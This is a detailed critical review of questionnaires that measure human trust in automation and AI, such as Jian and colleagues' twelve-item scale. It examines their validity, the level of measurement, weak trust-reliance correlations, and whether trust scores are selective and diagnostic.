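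The researchers collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word was related to trust, and also described trust and distrust in their own words. The researchers dropped irrelevant and ambiguous words and added new ones from the descriptions, which left 96 words. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some did this while thinking about trust between people, some about trust in automated systems, and some about trust in general.

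The researchers kept 30 words, half positively related to trust and half negatively. Another 30 students rated how similar the words were in all 435 pairs, and ten of them did so with automated systems in mind. A cluster analysis then grouped words that the students had rated as similar. It produced twelve clusters for automated systems, and the researchers wrote one statement for each. "Cruel" and "harm", for example, became a statement about harmful outcomes. The statement "The system is reliable" represents a cluster that included "reliability", "honesty", "friendship" and "love".

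These students connected much the same words with trust in automation as with trust between people. "Loyalty", for example, was among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems. Jian and colleagues inferred that findings about trust between people may also apply to machines. But none of the students had to use or assess a particular machine, so they may have relied on the everyday meaning of "trust", which would help explain the overlap.

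The participants also rated words, but the finished scale consists of statements. According to George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction, it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before publication. The database's expert reviewers found that the scale's development followed six of thirteen good practices. The missing seven included defining trust, measuring the scale's reliability and testing its validity.

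Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and described how to validate it by making an automated system worse and checking whether people both relied on the system less and rated it lower. Some researchers nevertheless adopted the scale as a finished instrument.

### What the twelve items are about

The items cover a wide range of subjects:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Trust by name | "I can trust the system" |
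| Confidence | "I am confident in the system" |
| Performance | The system is dependable; it is reliable |
| Harm | Its action will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
| Suspicion and caution | I am suspicious of its intent, action or output; I am wary of it |
| Dishonesty | It is deceptive; it behaves in an underhanded manner |
| Integrity and security | It has integrity; it provides security |
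| Familiarity | "I am familiar with the system" |

Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the five negative items (on harm, suspicion, caution and dishonesty) by subtracting each from 8, then average all twelve ratings.

This gives Bolton's third premise some support. The most popular trust score includes a rating of confidence and a rating of expected harm, each with the same weight as the one item that mentions trust. A defender of the score can reply that both ratings belong there, since expecting harm from a system is close to distrusting it.

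The familiarity item is harder to defend as a measure of trust. A user who has just started using a system might rate it 1 for familiarity and, a month later, 7. That raises the average by half a point, even if the user thinks no better of the system. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that the familiarity item correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the AI system, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust the system".

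Some items are also hard to answer. One item covers suspicion of both a system's intent and its output, so a translator who doubts only a translation program's output may struggle to answer it. Another item, "The system provides security", makes less sense for a program that recommends films than for a burglar alarm.

Many researchers reword questionnaires to suit their own system. Vereschak and colleagues estimated that more than half of publications modify the validated questionnaires they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even a small change like this can affect the answers, because people judge a technology partly by what it is called. Few researchers test the scale again after changing it.

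### Positive bias and the split between trust and distrust

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version of the survey is skewed towards positive ratings. The order of the items may be one reason. All five negative items come first, and people who have just disagreed with them may be more inclined to rate the system positively on the items that follow.

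If the skew is about the same for every system, it has little effect on comparisons. A team that gives the same questionnaire to users of two autopilots can still find out which one users trust more. The skew matters more when a company reports that its product scored 5 out of 7 and treats any score above the midpoint of 4 as a sign of trust.

The validation study *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) provides more detail on how people answer the two kinds of item. It showed 1,485 people two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants rated the AI on all twelve items.

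The researchers used the data to test Jian and colleagues' view that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. A model with one factor fitted badly, with an RMSEA (a common measure of misfit) of 0.157 against a target of below 0.06. A model with separate factors for the seven positive and five negative items lowered the RMSEA to 0.103, still above the target, but met the targets for two other measures of fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate trust and distrust scores and never combine them.

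Scharowski and colleagues contrast their correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust scores with the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues found, but the two correlations measure different things. Jian and colleagues compared ratings of words, and found that words some students rated as close to trust, such as "honesty", were rated by other students as far from distrust. Scharowski and colleagues compared people's answers about an AI system. "Generous" and "mean" are opposites, yet a person can be generous with money and mean with praise. Similarly, Jian and colleagues' result shows that "trust" and "distrust" are opposites, but leaves open whether a person can both trust and distrust the same machine.

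Separate scores can preserve information that a combined score loses. Suppose someone who has never used a chatbot answers 1, "not at all", to every item, because she has no grounds for either trust or suspicion. Her combined score is 3.5, close to the midpoint, which makes her look like someone with a moderate opinion. Her separate scores, 1 for trust and 1 for distrust, show that she has hardly formed an opinion.

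The evidence for two factors has a serious weakness, which Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge. People sometimes misread or skip over negative statements, and this alone can produce a second factor. In this scale, the distrust items are all negative and come first, followed by the trust items, which are all positive, so wording, position and subject all change at the same point. The emotional ratings are better evidence. Positive feelings correlated with trust at 0.41 but with distrust at only −0.17. If trust and distrust were merely opposites, the two correlations would have been about the same size.

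The dispute makes little difference for many purposes. Average trust was 2.57 points higher for the good chatbot than for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.50 points lower. For the cars, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05 points. A researcher who only wanted to know which AI people preferred would have reached the same answer with either score or with both combined.

The same averages also show how a combined score can make trust look higher. The good chatbot received 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, which becomes 5.69 when reversed. In all four groups, the reversed distrust score was about one point higher than the trust score. People were more willing to deny that they distrusted the AI than to say that they trusted it, so the five reversed items raised the combined average by roughly 0.4 points.

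### How well the scores respond and predict

McGrath and colleagues tested the scale differently, using written stories. In one study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans or an app that diagnoses illnesses. Half read that the system had worked well, and the rest read that it had worked badly. The phone assistant that worked badly, for instance, recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. Average trust in the car was 4.55 when it worked well and 2.95 when it did not, and the differences for the other two systems were similar.

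A second study varied the assistant's integrity instead of its performance. The bad assistant put companies that had paid for placement at the top of its list without saying so. Trust scores fell by a similar amount, so the scale is sensitive to at least two kinds of fault. However, the faults in these stories, like those in the videos, were obvious. The results don't show whether scores would change if a system's accuracy fell from 94 to 91 per cent.

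The tests of convergent validity had mixed results. People who said they generally trust machines gave higher scores to systems that worked well, but in the first study this tendency had no detectable effect on their scores for systems that worked badly. A general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to the scores. This is more of a problem for the idea that trust in machines is an extension of trust in people than for the scale.

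Because twelve items take too long to answer repeatedly during a task, McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version. It kept the items on confidence and reliability and the one that uses the word "trust". In two further studies, with about 180 people each, average scores for the good and bad phone assistants differed more on the short version (5.22 and 2.66) than on the full one (5.05 and 3.45).

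Dishonesty also affected scores on the short version, which has no item about honesty. The average was 2.92 when the assistant favoured companies that had paid, close to the 2.66 for an assistant that was merely bad at its job. From either score, a designer could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the problem was dishonesty or incompetence.

The three-item scale had an alpha of 0.97, which McGrath and colleagues call excellent but which is too high by Razin and Feigh's standard. With three items, that alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so people gave nearly the same answer to all three. They seem to have treated "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "I can trust the AI assistant" as almost the same statement. That fits the sceptical view that a trust rating is an estimate of whether the system will be right. However, the stories gave readers little reason to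 separate confidence from trust. A story about accurate software that spies on its users might have given them one.

Both versions predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation. In the study of good and bad performance, a statistical model with predictors including age, a general tendency to trust machines and whether the system in the story was good or bad explained 63 per cent of the variation in these intentions. Adding the short version's score raised this to 85 per cent.

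This strong result is less impressive than it looks, because McGrath and colleagues chose the three items partly for how well they correlated with intentions in the earlier studies. Readers also rated their trust and their intentions one after the other, about the same imaginary system, with nothing at stake. McGrath and colleagues recognise that intentions are not behaviour and recommend that others test the scale against what people do.

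A trust score also does not show whether someone uses AI well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, classes both versions of the scale as measures of beliefs and judgements. The review also found that people are poor judges of their own knowledge of AI. Across three studies, the pooled correlation between their self-ratings and their results on objective tests was only 0.055.

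### Sixty-two questionnaires and ten factors

Razin and Feigh found 62 different trust questionnaires in the experiments they collected, which ran up to June 2021. A third of the experiments used a questionnaire that the researchers had made themselves, though often with items borrowed from other questionnaires. Nearly a quarter of the 62 had no analysis of reliability or validity, and about as many had only Cronbach's alpha. These findings seem to support critics who describe trust measurement as disordered.

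Razin and Feigh argue that much of the disorder among trust questionnaires comes from inconsistent names. They compared the factors in 25 questionnaires that had evidence of reliability and validity, and sorted them all into ten groups. The most common factor, found in 19 questionnaires, is the belief that the system is capable of its task. Different researchers had called this competence, performance, functionality, usefulness or cognitive trust. The second most common, found in 15, is the belief that the system will support the user's goals, which had names such as purpose, helpfulness and benevolence. Twelve questionnaires had a factor for how well the user and the system understand each other, which some researchers called process.

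These three groups roughly match Lee and See's performance, purpose and process. Some of the other seven, such as familiarity and a general faith in technology, are better described as influences on trust than as parts of it. Another, the intention to use the system, comes after trust. The mapping also shows that questionnaires use the same word for different things. A factor named "reliance" was about following rules in one questionnaire, dependable performance in others, and the decision to use the system in yet another.

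Teams from robotics, online shopping and automation often did not read each other's work, but they kept finding similar groups of answers. This is the strongest argument against the claim that trust researchers are all measuring different things, because the groups should have had much less in common if trust were only a vague word.

The questionnaires agree partly because many teams took items from older ones, though, and similar items tend to produce similar factors. Razin and Feigh also used judgement to group the factors. They admit that trust is not sharply separated from its causes, and that two of their groups, trust in a system's support and trust in its adherence to norms, can overlap so much that researchers cannot tell them apart.

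If trust has several parts, a single total can hide differences between people, even if researchers have identified those parts correctly. Two people can get the same average score when one thinks the system is capable but hostile and the other thinks it is well meant but incompetent. Razin and Feigh's result therefore supports questionnaires with a separate score for each part more than it supports the single number that most users of Jian and colleagues' scale report.

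### Why "trust fell by 20 per cent" usually means nothing

A trust score is a number, but not every calculation with numbers makes sense for it. That depends on the level of measurement:

- On an **ordinal** scale, only the order matters. The runner who came second was slower than the winner, but the places don't show by how much.
- On an **interval** scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
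- On a **ratio** scale, zero means that nothing is there. Four kilograms is twice as much as two.

If trust ratings were only ordinal, even averages would be doubtful. Suppose two users both rate a system 4, while two users of another system rate it 2 and 5. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the first system seems more trusted. But ordinal numbers only give the order of the answers, so a researcher could just as well label the fifth answer 8. The same answers would then give the second system an average of 5, which is higher than the first system's.

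Wei, Bolton and Humphrey (2020) had people rate simulated drone flights to test what level of measurement trust ratings reach. They found evidence that the ratings were interval measurements for most participants but ratio measurements for only a few.

An experiment that Bolton helped to run suggests that most people use a trust rating scale with fairly even steps, so researchers can usually compare differences between one person's ratings. Comparing ratings from different people also requires assuming that their steps are the same size, but one person's step may be twice as large as another's. When comparing two systems, researchers can reduce this problem by having the same people rate both.

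Percentages are another matter, because they need a true zero. Suppose average trust in a system falls by one answer on a seven-point scale. The size of the fall in per cent depends on how the researcher numbered the answers:

| Numbering | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| 0 to 6 | 4 | 3 | −25% |
| −3 to +3 | 1 | 0 | −100% |

On an interval scale, all three numberings are equally correct. Adding a constant *b* to every score leaves the difference between two scores, *x*₂ − *x*₁, unchanged, but the proportional change becomes (*x*₂ − *x*₁) ÷ (*x*₁ + *b*), which can take almost any size, depending on *b*.

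Where zero falls on a trust scale depends on the disputed question of whether trust and distrust are separate or opposite ends of one line. If they are separate, "not at all" is a natural zero for trust. If they are opposites, zero lies somewhere in the middle, where a person neither trusts nor distrusts the system, and the lowest ratings are negative.

Percentage differences in trust can mislead because they depend on where a scale's numbering starts. Average trust in the bad phone assistant was 32 per cent lower than in the good one on the twelve-item scale and 49 per cent lower on the three-item scale. If McGrath and colleagues had numbered the answers from 0 to 6, the same answers would have given 40 and 61 per cent. They reported the averages instead of percentages, along with the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. That difference was 1.6 standard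 deviations on the twelve-item scale and 2.1 on the three-item scale, and it would be the same wherever the numbering started.

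## Whether people who report more trust rely more

Most researchers who collect trust ratings hope to predict what people will do. Muir and Moray found good support for this in a simulated plant, where trust in the automation had a "high positive correlation" with use of it. Operators used the automation they trusted and worked by hand where they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less closely they watched it. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could help engineers predict, and even improve, how operators share work with automation.

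Later researchers have mostly found a much weaker link between trust and reliance. Both tend to rise when a system improves, but a trust score poorly predicts which of two people will rely on the system more.

### Twenty-five correlations

In the opening chapter of a 2023 dissertation, Patton gathered 25 published correlations, from ten articles, between people's answers to trust questionnaires and their reliance on automation. Reliance meant switching the automation on in some experiments and agreeing with its alarms or recommendations in others. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. Eight are negative, and Patton gives the weighted mean as 0.15.

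The square of 0.15 is 0.0225, so differences in trust account for about 2 per cent of the differences in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve and two people are picked at random, the one with the higher trust score relies more with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π, where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For a correlation of 0.15 the probability is 55 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. For 0.71 it is 75 per cent.

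The correlation of 0.71 comes from Muir and Moray's second experiment, for which Patton lists six participants. The table also has a correlation of −0.16 from the same article, again with six people. With so few participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.71 runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.97, so this well-known result is compatible with both a very strong relationship and none at all.

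Patton's average has several problems. Five of the 25 correlations come from a 2020 article by Chien and colleagues, two from 360 people and three from groups of 120. The three groups add up to 360, so these are probably the same people counted more than once. Weighting the correlations by sample size gives this article half of the total weight, and without it the mean drops to 0.10. Another four correlations come from one sample of 98. Patton also points out that Wiczorek and Meyer gave a figure for the significant correlation with reliance but none for the nonsignificant correlation with compliance. Omissions like that raise the average. The dissertation also gives the mean as 0.13 in one place and 0.15 in another.

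Trust scores predict reliance poorly, whether the correct correlation is 0.10 or 0.16. Even at the higher figure, trust explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in reliance.

One fair objection is that measurement noise lowers any correlation. If 80 per cent of the variation in trust ratings and 60 per cent of the variation in measured reliance were real, the underlying correlation would be 0.15 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.60), or 0.22, and trust would still account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in reliance. A better objection is that the average combines very different experiments. Trust may matter a good deal in some and hardly at all in others, although some of the spread would arise by chance in samples this small.

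Patton separately averaged the correlations between trust and monitoring and got −0.14, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to check it slightly less. The average was −0.31 after Patton excluded an experiment in which people had to click to see extra information and those with more trust clicked more. Patton therefore suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is thin, because the −0.31 is based on two correlations from a sample of 35 people and one from Muir and Moray's sample of six. The same review also includes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) in which people with a higher workload looked at the automated task less but also trusted the automation less, so fewer glances did not indicate more trust.

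### Differences between people and changes within a person

All the correlations between trust and reliance in Patton's table compare people with each other. They don't show what happens when one person's trust changes, and the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose three insurance clerks can use an AI tool to draft their letters, and an update makes the tool better:

| Clerk | Trust before (1 to 7) | Letters drafted with the tool | Trust after | Letters drafted with the tool |
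|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 70% | 4 | 80% |
| Ben | 4 | 60% | 5 | 70% |
| Cleo | 5 | 50% | 6 | 60% |

Every clerk used the tool more when they trusted it more. But a researcher who surveyed the clerks only once, before or after the update, would find a correlation of −1 between trust and use, and might conclude that trust discourages use. Ana may use the tool most because she has the most claims to handle and the least time to write.

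Lee and Moray's work may contain a real example of this. Patton's table includes three correlations from their 1992 experiment with 18 operators, all between −0.17 and −0.23. Lee's later model, by contrast, explained most of the variation in use, but it also included self-confidence and each operator's previous behaviour.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that deliberately changed how reliable the automation was. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed these separately and found that better automation raised both trust and reliance, but that trust ratings rose twice as fast. That ratio depends on how one converts points on a rating scale into percentages of use. Suppose a more accurate alarm raises average trust from 50 to 70 out of 100, and the share of alarms that people act on from 50 to 60 per cent. An engineer who expected compliance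 to rise as much as trust would have forecast a 20-point increase, twice what occurred.

In one experiment that Patton describes, trust and reliance rose together even when the experimenters changed only how reliable people thought the automation was. A company that improves its product and sees average trust go up can therefore expect some increase in use, but it could not tell from the same scores which employees will use the product most.

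When trust and reliance rise together, this does not show that trust caused the extra reliance. People may both trust a system more and rely on it more because it is right more often. Reliance could also increase trust. Sheridan suggested in 1989 that people who depend on automation come to trust it because they want to trust the things they depend on.

### When trust and reliance separate

Hoff and Bashir expected the link between trust and reliance to weaken in certain conditions, and Patton lists two main ones. In the first, people can't judge how much the automation is helping them. A farmer whose irrigation computer decides when to water never sees the crop he would have had without it, so he may keep a poor opinion of the computer and still leave it running for years.

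Reported trust can also fail to predict reliance when people have little freedom to decide whether to rely on a system. On a ward where every nurse must follow the dosing system every time, reliance is 100 per cent for everybody. Because reliance doesn't vary, it cannot correlate with trust, however much the nurses' trust differs.

Hoff and Bashir also named circumstances that can change reliance while trust stays the same. These include the effort of switching a system on, the alternatives to it, time pressure, how well operators understand the situation and how they feel physically.

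*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. How much the students relied on AI seems to have depended most on what other help was available. They trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for help because they were afraid of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it a great deal. One student called it terrible at maths, but the only option for someone stuck at two in the morning.

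Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers relied on what the students said about their habits instead of observing them. But these students' use of AI depended partly on how embarrassing it was to ask a person, and most trust questionnaires would miss this because their questions are about the AI.

### Seventeen Army aviators

If Hoff and Bashir are right, trust should predict use fairly well among people who are free to switch automation on and off. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave that freedom to 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In four simulator trials of about five minutes each, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to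 the automation whenever they liked, and an on-screen prompt suggested doing so if their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

The aviators rated their general trust in automation before they started and completed Jian and colleagues' twelve-item trust questionnaire after every trial. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted the prompts. None of these relationships was close to significant.

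The task predicted reliance much better than reported trust did. Aviators handed resource management over to the automation without being prompted in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

Seventeen aviators are too few to support the conclusion by Ranes and colleagues that the aviators' stated trust had no relationship with their use of the automation. A simple correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review, researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The experiment does show that the kind of task had an effect large enough to appear among 17 aviators, while trust did not.

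Two features of the experiment may also have hidden a link between trust and reliance. The aviators filled in the twelve items after each trial, so the score came later than the behaviour it was supposed to predict. They also used the automation about equally at 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough. If the aviators could not tell the difference in trials this short, Hoff and Bashir's first condition would apply, and one should expect a weak link.

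### An assistant that was wrong four times running

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people much better reasons for distrust. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. For one group of students, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, it argued against the student's original answer, so it was right for about half of them.

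Sixty-one per cent of this group adopted its fifth answer. But when the researchers later asked participants how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, their average rating was only 2.5 out of 7.

Some of the 61 per cent may have switched by chance, because the fifth question was the one each student had been least sure about. Jones and colleagues assumed that a student with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, which averaged 40 per cent. On that assumption, the assistant persuaded about 20 more students in every 100 than would have switched by chance. Switching to its answer is still hard to defend as a strategy, because the students had no way of knowing that the pattern would stop at the fifth question. When there are only two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since one can choose the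 opposite.

It would be a mistake to read these figures as proof that ratings and behaviour are unrelated. They are averages for a group, so they don't show whether the students who gave the lowest ratings were the ones who followed the advice. Across the three groups, ratings and behaviour fell in the same order:

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Average rating (1 to 7) | Adopted its fifth answer |
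|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

Reliance stayed surprisingly high when the rating was low, and the students' uncertainty probably explains much of this. A person with no idea of the answer may accept one even from an adviser she would never choose. In the fourth conversation, which was about a question on which the students had been very confident, only 35 per cent gave in when the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them.

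In a second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. They adopted the assistant's fifth answer about equally often whether it had always been right (90 per cent) or always wrong (89 per cent). Asked how often the assistant had said something incorrect, they rated the accurate one 3.0 out of 7 and the inaccurate one 4.0. Observing behaviour alone would have missed this small difference, so replacing ratings with observation, as critics propose, could lose information.

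Jones and colleagues describe following the assistant's advice as "trust" in their abstract. The percentages they give there come from two later experiments, and they count different things:

| Percentages | Who gave the advice | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| 67% and 21% | An assistant that had been always right or always wrong, with the correct answers shown | Students who gave up a correct answer they were sure of for the assistant's wrong one |
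| 38% and 48% | The same two assistants, without the correct answers shown | The same |
| 83% and 65% | An AI or a human adviser | Conversations that ended with the participant choosing the adviser's answer |

The difference between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant. The last pair is the easiest to misread because it covers all five conversations, and in two of them the adviser argued for the answer the participant had already given. A participant who kept her own answer in those two added to the adviser's total. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of participants if it had been right every time before and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51 and 45 per cent.

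Using "trust" for all this hides another cause of the behaviour, the quality of the argument. A student may accept an answer because the explanation convinced her, whatever she thinks of the assistant. In the third experiment, 17 per cent of students who saw only a one-line hint naming an answer adopted it on the last question, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. The contrast between a trust rating of 2.5 and a 61 per cent rate of following advice can arise only if trusting an adviser and following the advice are different things.

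### One score with two names

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026), a study of AI fact-checking, reports a higher correlation than most of those in Patton's table. Its 208 participants each judged eight claims with an AI system that gave a verdict, a percentage for its certainty and two documents as evidence. For each claim, they chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Afterwards, participants filled in a ten-item trust scale. The correlation between their scores and how often they had used the AI's verdict was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in use.

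Part of the link between reported trust and reliance may come from the questions. Six of the ten items are about whether the system is competent, capable, honest, truthful and well meant. The other four are about relying on it, such as whether the participant "would not hesitate to use the information" it supplied. Someone who has just used the AI's verdict on seven claims out of eight will probably agree with that item, so the score partly measures the behaviour it is meant to explain.

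A more serious problem is that the positive overall correlation is inconsistent with the results for the separate groups. Participants were in three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, and Warren and colleagues report negative correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within them. Combining the groups could produce a positive correlation only if the groups with more trust also used the AI much more. But the groups were almost alike, with average trust scores of 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the AI's verdict 52, 58 and 54 per cent of the time. Differences that small can shift the combined correlation by only about 0.01, so it should have been around −0.3.

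A reversed sign would not explain the discrepancy either, because even if the three correlations were positive, the combined figure could hardly be higher than 0.36. A simple misprint is also unlikely, because each figure fits the significance test printed beside it. At least one of the two analyses must contain an error or use a different variable from the one described.

The positive result is the more plausible of the two, because participants with higher trust scores also used the AI's explanations more and the evidence less. One participant also wrote that they had to check the AI's claims because they didn't trust it. However, the figure of 0.425 is too uncertain to rely on until someone reanalyses the data.

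The same numbers, including the 0.425 and the three negative correlations, appear in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen. Jingyi Sun co-authored the fact-checking paper, and the thesis lists it among the papers it reproduces verbatim, so the data are the same. However, the thesis describes the trust scale as "essentially measuring subjective reliance on AI output" and reports a correlation between subjective reliance and behaviour. Given the verbatim reproduction, the new name probably comes from the version of the paper that appeared at a conference later in 2026.

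The finding depends on whether the questionnaire score is called trust or expected reliance. If it is called trust, the finding is that people who trusted the AI more relied on it more, which is a claim about how an attitude relates to behaviour. If it is called expected reliance, the finding is that people who said they would rely on the AI more did so, which is mainly a check on how well people describe themselves. Nobody could tell from the correlation which description is right.

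Neither name fits all ten items. "Subjective reliance" is an odd term for an opinion about whether a system is honest, and "trust" doesn't describe the four items about using the system. If Warren and colleagues had reported the two sets of items separately, a correlation between the six items about the AI's qualities and the use of its verdicts would show whether people who think well of the system rely on it more. A reviewer who sorted studies by the names of their measures could also count the same 208 people twice, once as evidence about trust and once as evidence about self-reported reliance.

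## Whether a trust score is selective or diagnostic

Bolton concludes that a trust score is not selective, because it responds to things other than trust, and not diagnostic, because nobody can tell from the score what produced it. The weak correlations between trust scores and reliance don't settle whether this is correct. A score could measure trust perfectly and still predict behaviour badly, because people have other reasons to use a machine or leave it alone.

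### What changes a trust score besides performance

Suppose a hospital gives its delivery robot a friendlier voice, and staff then rate their trust in it a point higher. They may trust it more, in which case the score has recorded a real change in attitude, though perhaps an unwise one, since the robot delivers no better than before. Or their trust may be the same, and they gave higher ratings because the questionnaire includes questions about how pleasant the robot is to deal with. Only the second case counts against selectivity, because the answers changed and trust did not. Bolton's point that many things affect a trust score therefore proves little until someone works out which of them change trust and which change only the answers.

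Explainability, meaning how well people can see why an AI system gave its answer, is one such influence. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) found 1,305 papers on trust and explainability and pooled 90 of them. The average correlation was 0.196, so explainability accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text, and it is weak by the thresholds they cite.

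The correlation also varies widely between studies. Given the spread Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a typical setting could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4. This is not surprising, because an explanation can reveal a poor method as well as a sound one, and a user who learns that the method is poor should trust the system less.

Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", in which a company presents selected facts to win people's trust, from "trust empowerment", in which it gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. Their analysis covers both, so it can't show how much of the extra trust was well informed. But trust won with selected facts is still trust, so a trust score should include it.

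Appearance is a harder case. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on robots and virtual agents that people find unsettling, describes an experiment by Nie and colleagues with 39 people and a 36-centimetre humanoid robot. People who held the robot's hand gave higher trust ratings when the experimenters had warmed it. A warm hand is no evidence that a robot works well, but it might still make people trust the robot more. But the trust questionnaire covered "immediacy" (roughly, how close one feels to the robot) as well as reliability, so a warm hand could raise the immediacy part of the score without affecting trust.

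*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites a similar finding by Waytz and colleagues, that people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had humanlike features. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), behaviour that makes a machine seem socially close can even offset the effect of low reliability on people's emotional trust. If so, a company could make its assistant friendlier and less accurate in the same update and see no change in the trust score.

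The evidence on workload is thinner. In the experiment by Pearson et al., trust in automation fell as workload rose, but *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites findings that showing people more about what a system is doing can raise both trust and workload. A busy operator might have good reason to trust a system less, for instance if she no longer has time to catch its mistakes. She might also be tired and irritable and give everything a low rating. Researchers could check by also asking her to rate something unrelated, such as her chair. If that rating falls too, her mood has probably lowered the trust score.

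Prior attitudes can also affect trust scores. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed Jian and colleagues' questionnaire after working with automation of varying reliability. Both the automation's reliability and people's general propensity to trust predicted the scores. The reported test statistics imply that reliability explained about 15 per cent of the variation that propensity did not explain, and that propensity explained about 9 per cent of the variation that reliability did not. By this measure, propensity mattered more than half as much as reliability, at least over the range of reliability tested. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), however, propensity to trust had no detectable influence on the trust people reported after using the system.

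A prior attitude can affect a trust score by changing how people judge what they see. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, people who trusted AI in general also trusted AI financial advice more, with a coefficient of 0.202. Once the analysis included their specific judgements of the advice, such as its quality and safety, the coefficient dropped to 0.046 and was no longer statistically significant. People who trust AI in general may see more merit in its advice, so their higher scores would accurately reflect higher trust. Or they may give favourable answers to any question, which would inflate both their judgements and their trust ratings.

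Most of these experiments can't distinguish a change in trust from a change in how people answer, because nobody has an independent measure of trust. But researchers can change something that shouldn't affect trust and check whether the score changes. Trust ratings passed this kind of test on the virtual ramp, where greater danger had no detectable effect on them. Jian and colleagues' scale fails another, because its familiarity item lets the score rise with time alone. Selectivity therefore depends on the questionnaire and the particular influence, so Bolton's general verdict is too sweeping. Few researchers have run such tests, though, so users of a trust score shouldn't assume it is selective either.

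### Four doctors who all answer 3

Even a perfectly selective score might not be diagnostic. Suppose four doctors at one practice use an AI system that summarises hospital letters. All four rate their trust in it as 3 out of 7.

| Doctor | Reason for the 3 | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Hale | She found the wrong drug dose in two summaries. | Fixing the errors and testing the system again |
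| Dr Ito | He can't see which part of the letter a summary comes from. | A link from each sentence to the original passage |
| Dr Khan | She suspects that the vendor sells patients' data. | An independent audit, or another vendor |
| Dr Lund | He thinks the summaries are good, but he handles suspected cancers, where one missed sentence could cost a life. | A second reader for urgent letters |

The practice manager sees an average of 3 and buys the feature that links summaries to the letters. Dr Ito now answers 6, the others still answer 3, and the average rises to 3.75. The feature solved Dr Ito's problem completely and did nothing for the other three, but the manager might conclude from the average that it helped everyone a little. The weak average effect of explanations could partly arise in the same way, although Atf and Lewis have no data on why each person lacked trust.

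They do describe a case in which explanation was the wrong remedy. Cech and Wagner worked with residents of a district of Vienna on a digital platform that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the platform calculated the figures, but it did little to change their experience of the platform or their intention to use it. Like Dr Khan, they cared about who was behind the system, and they trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

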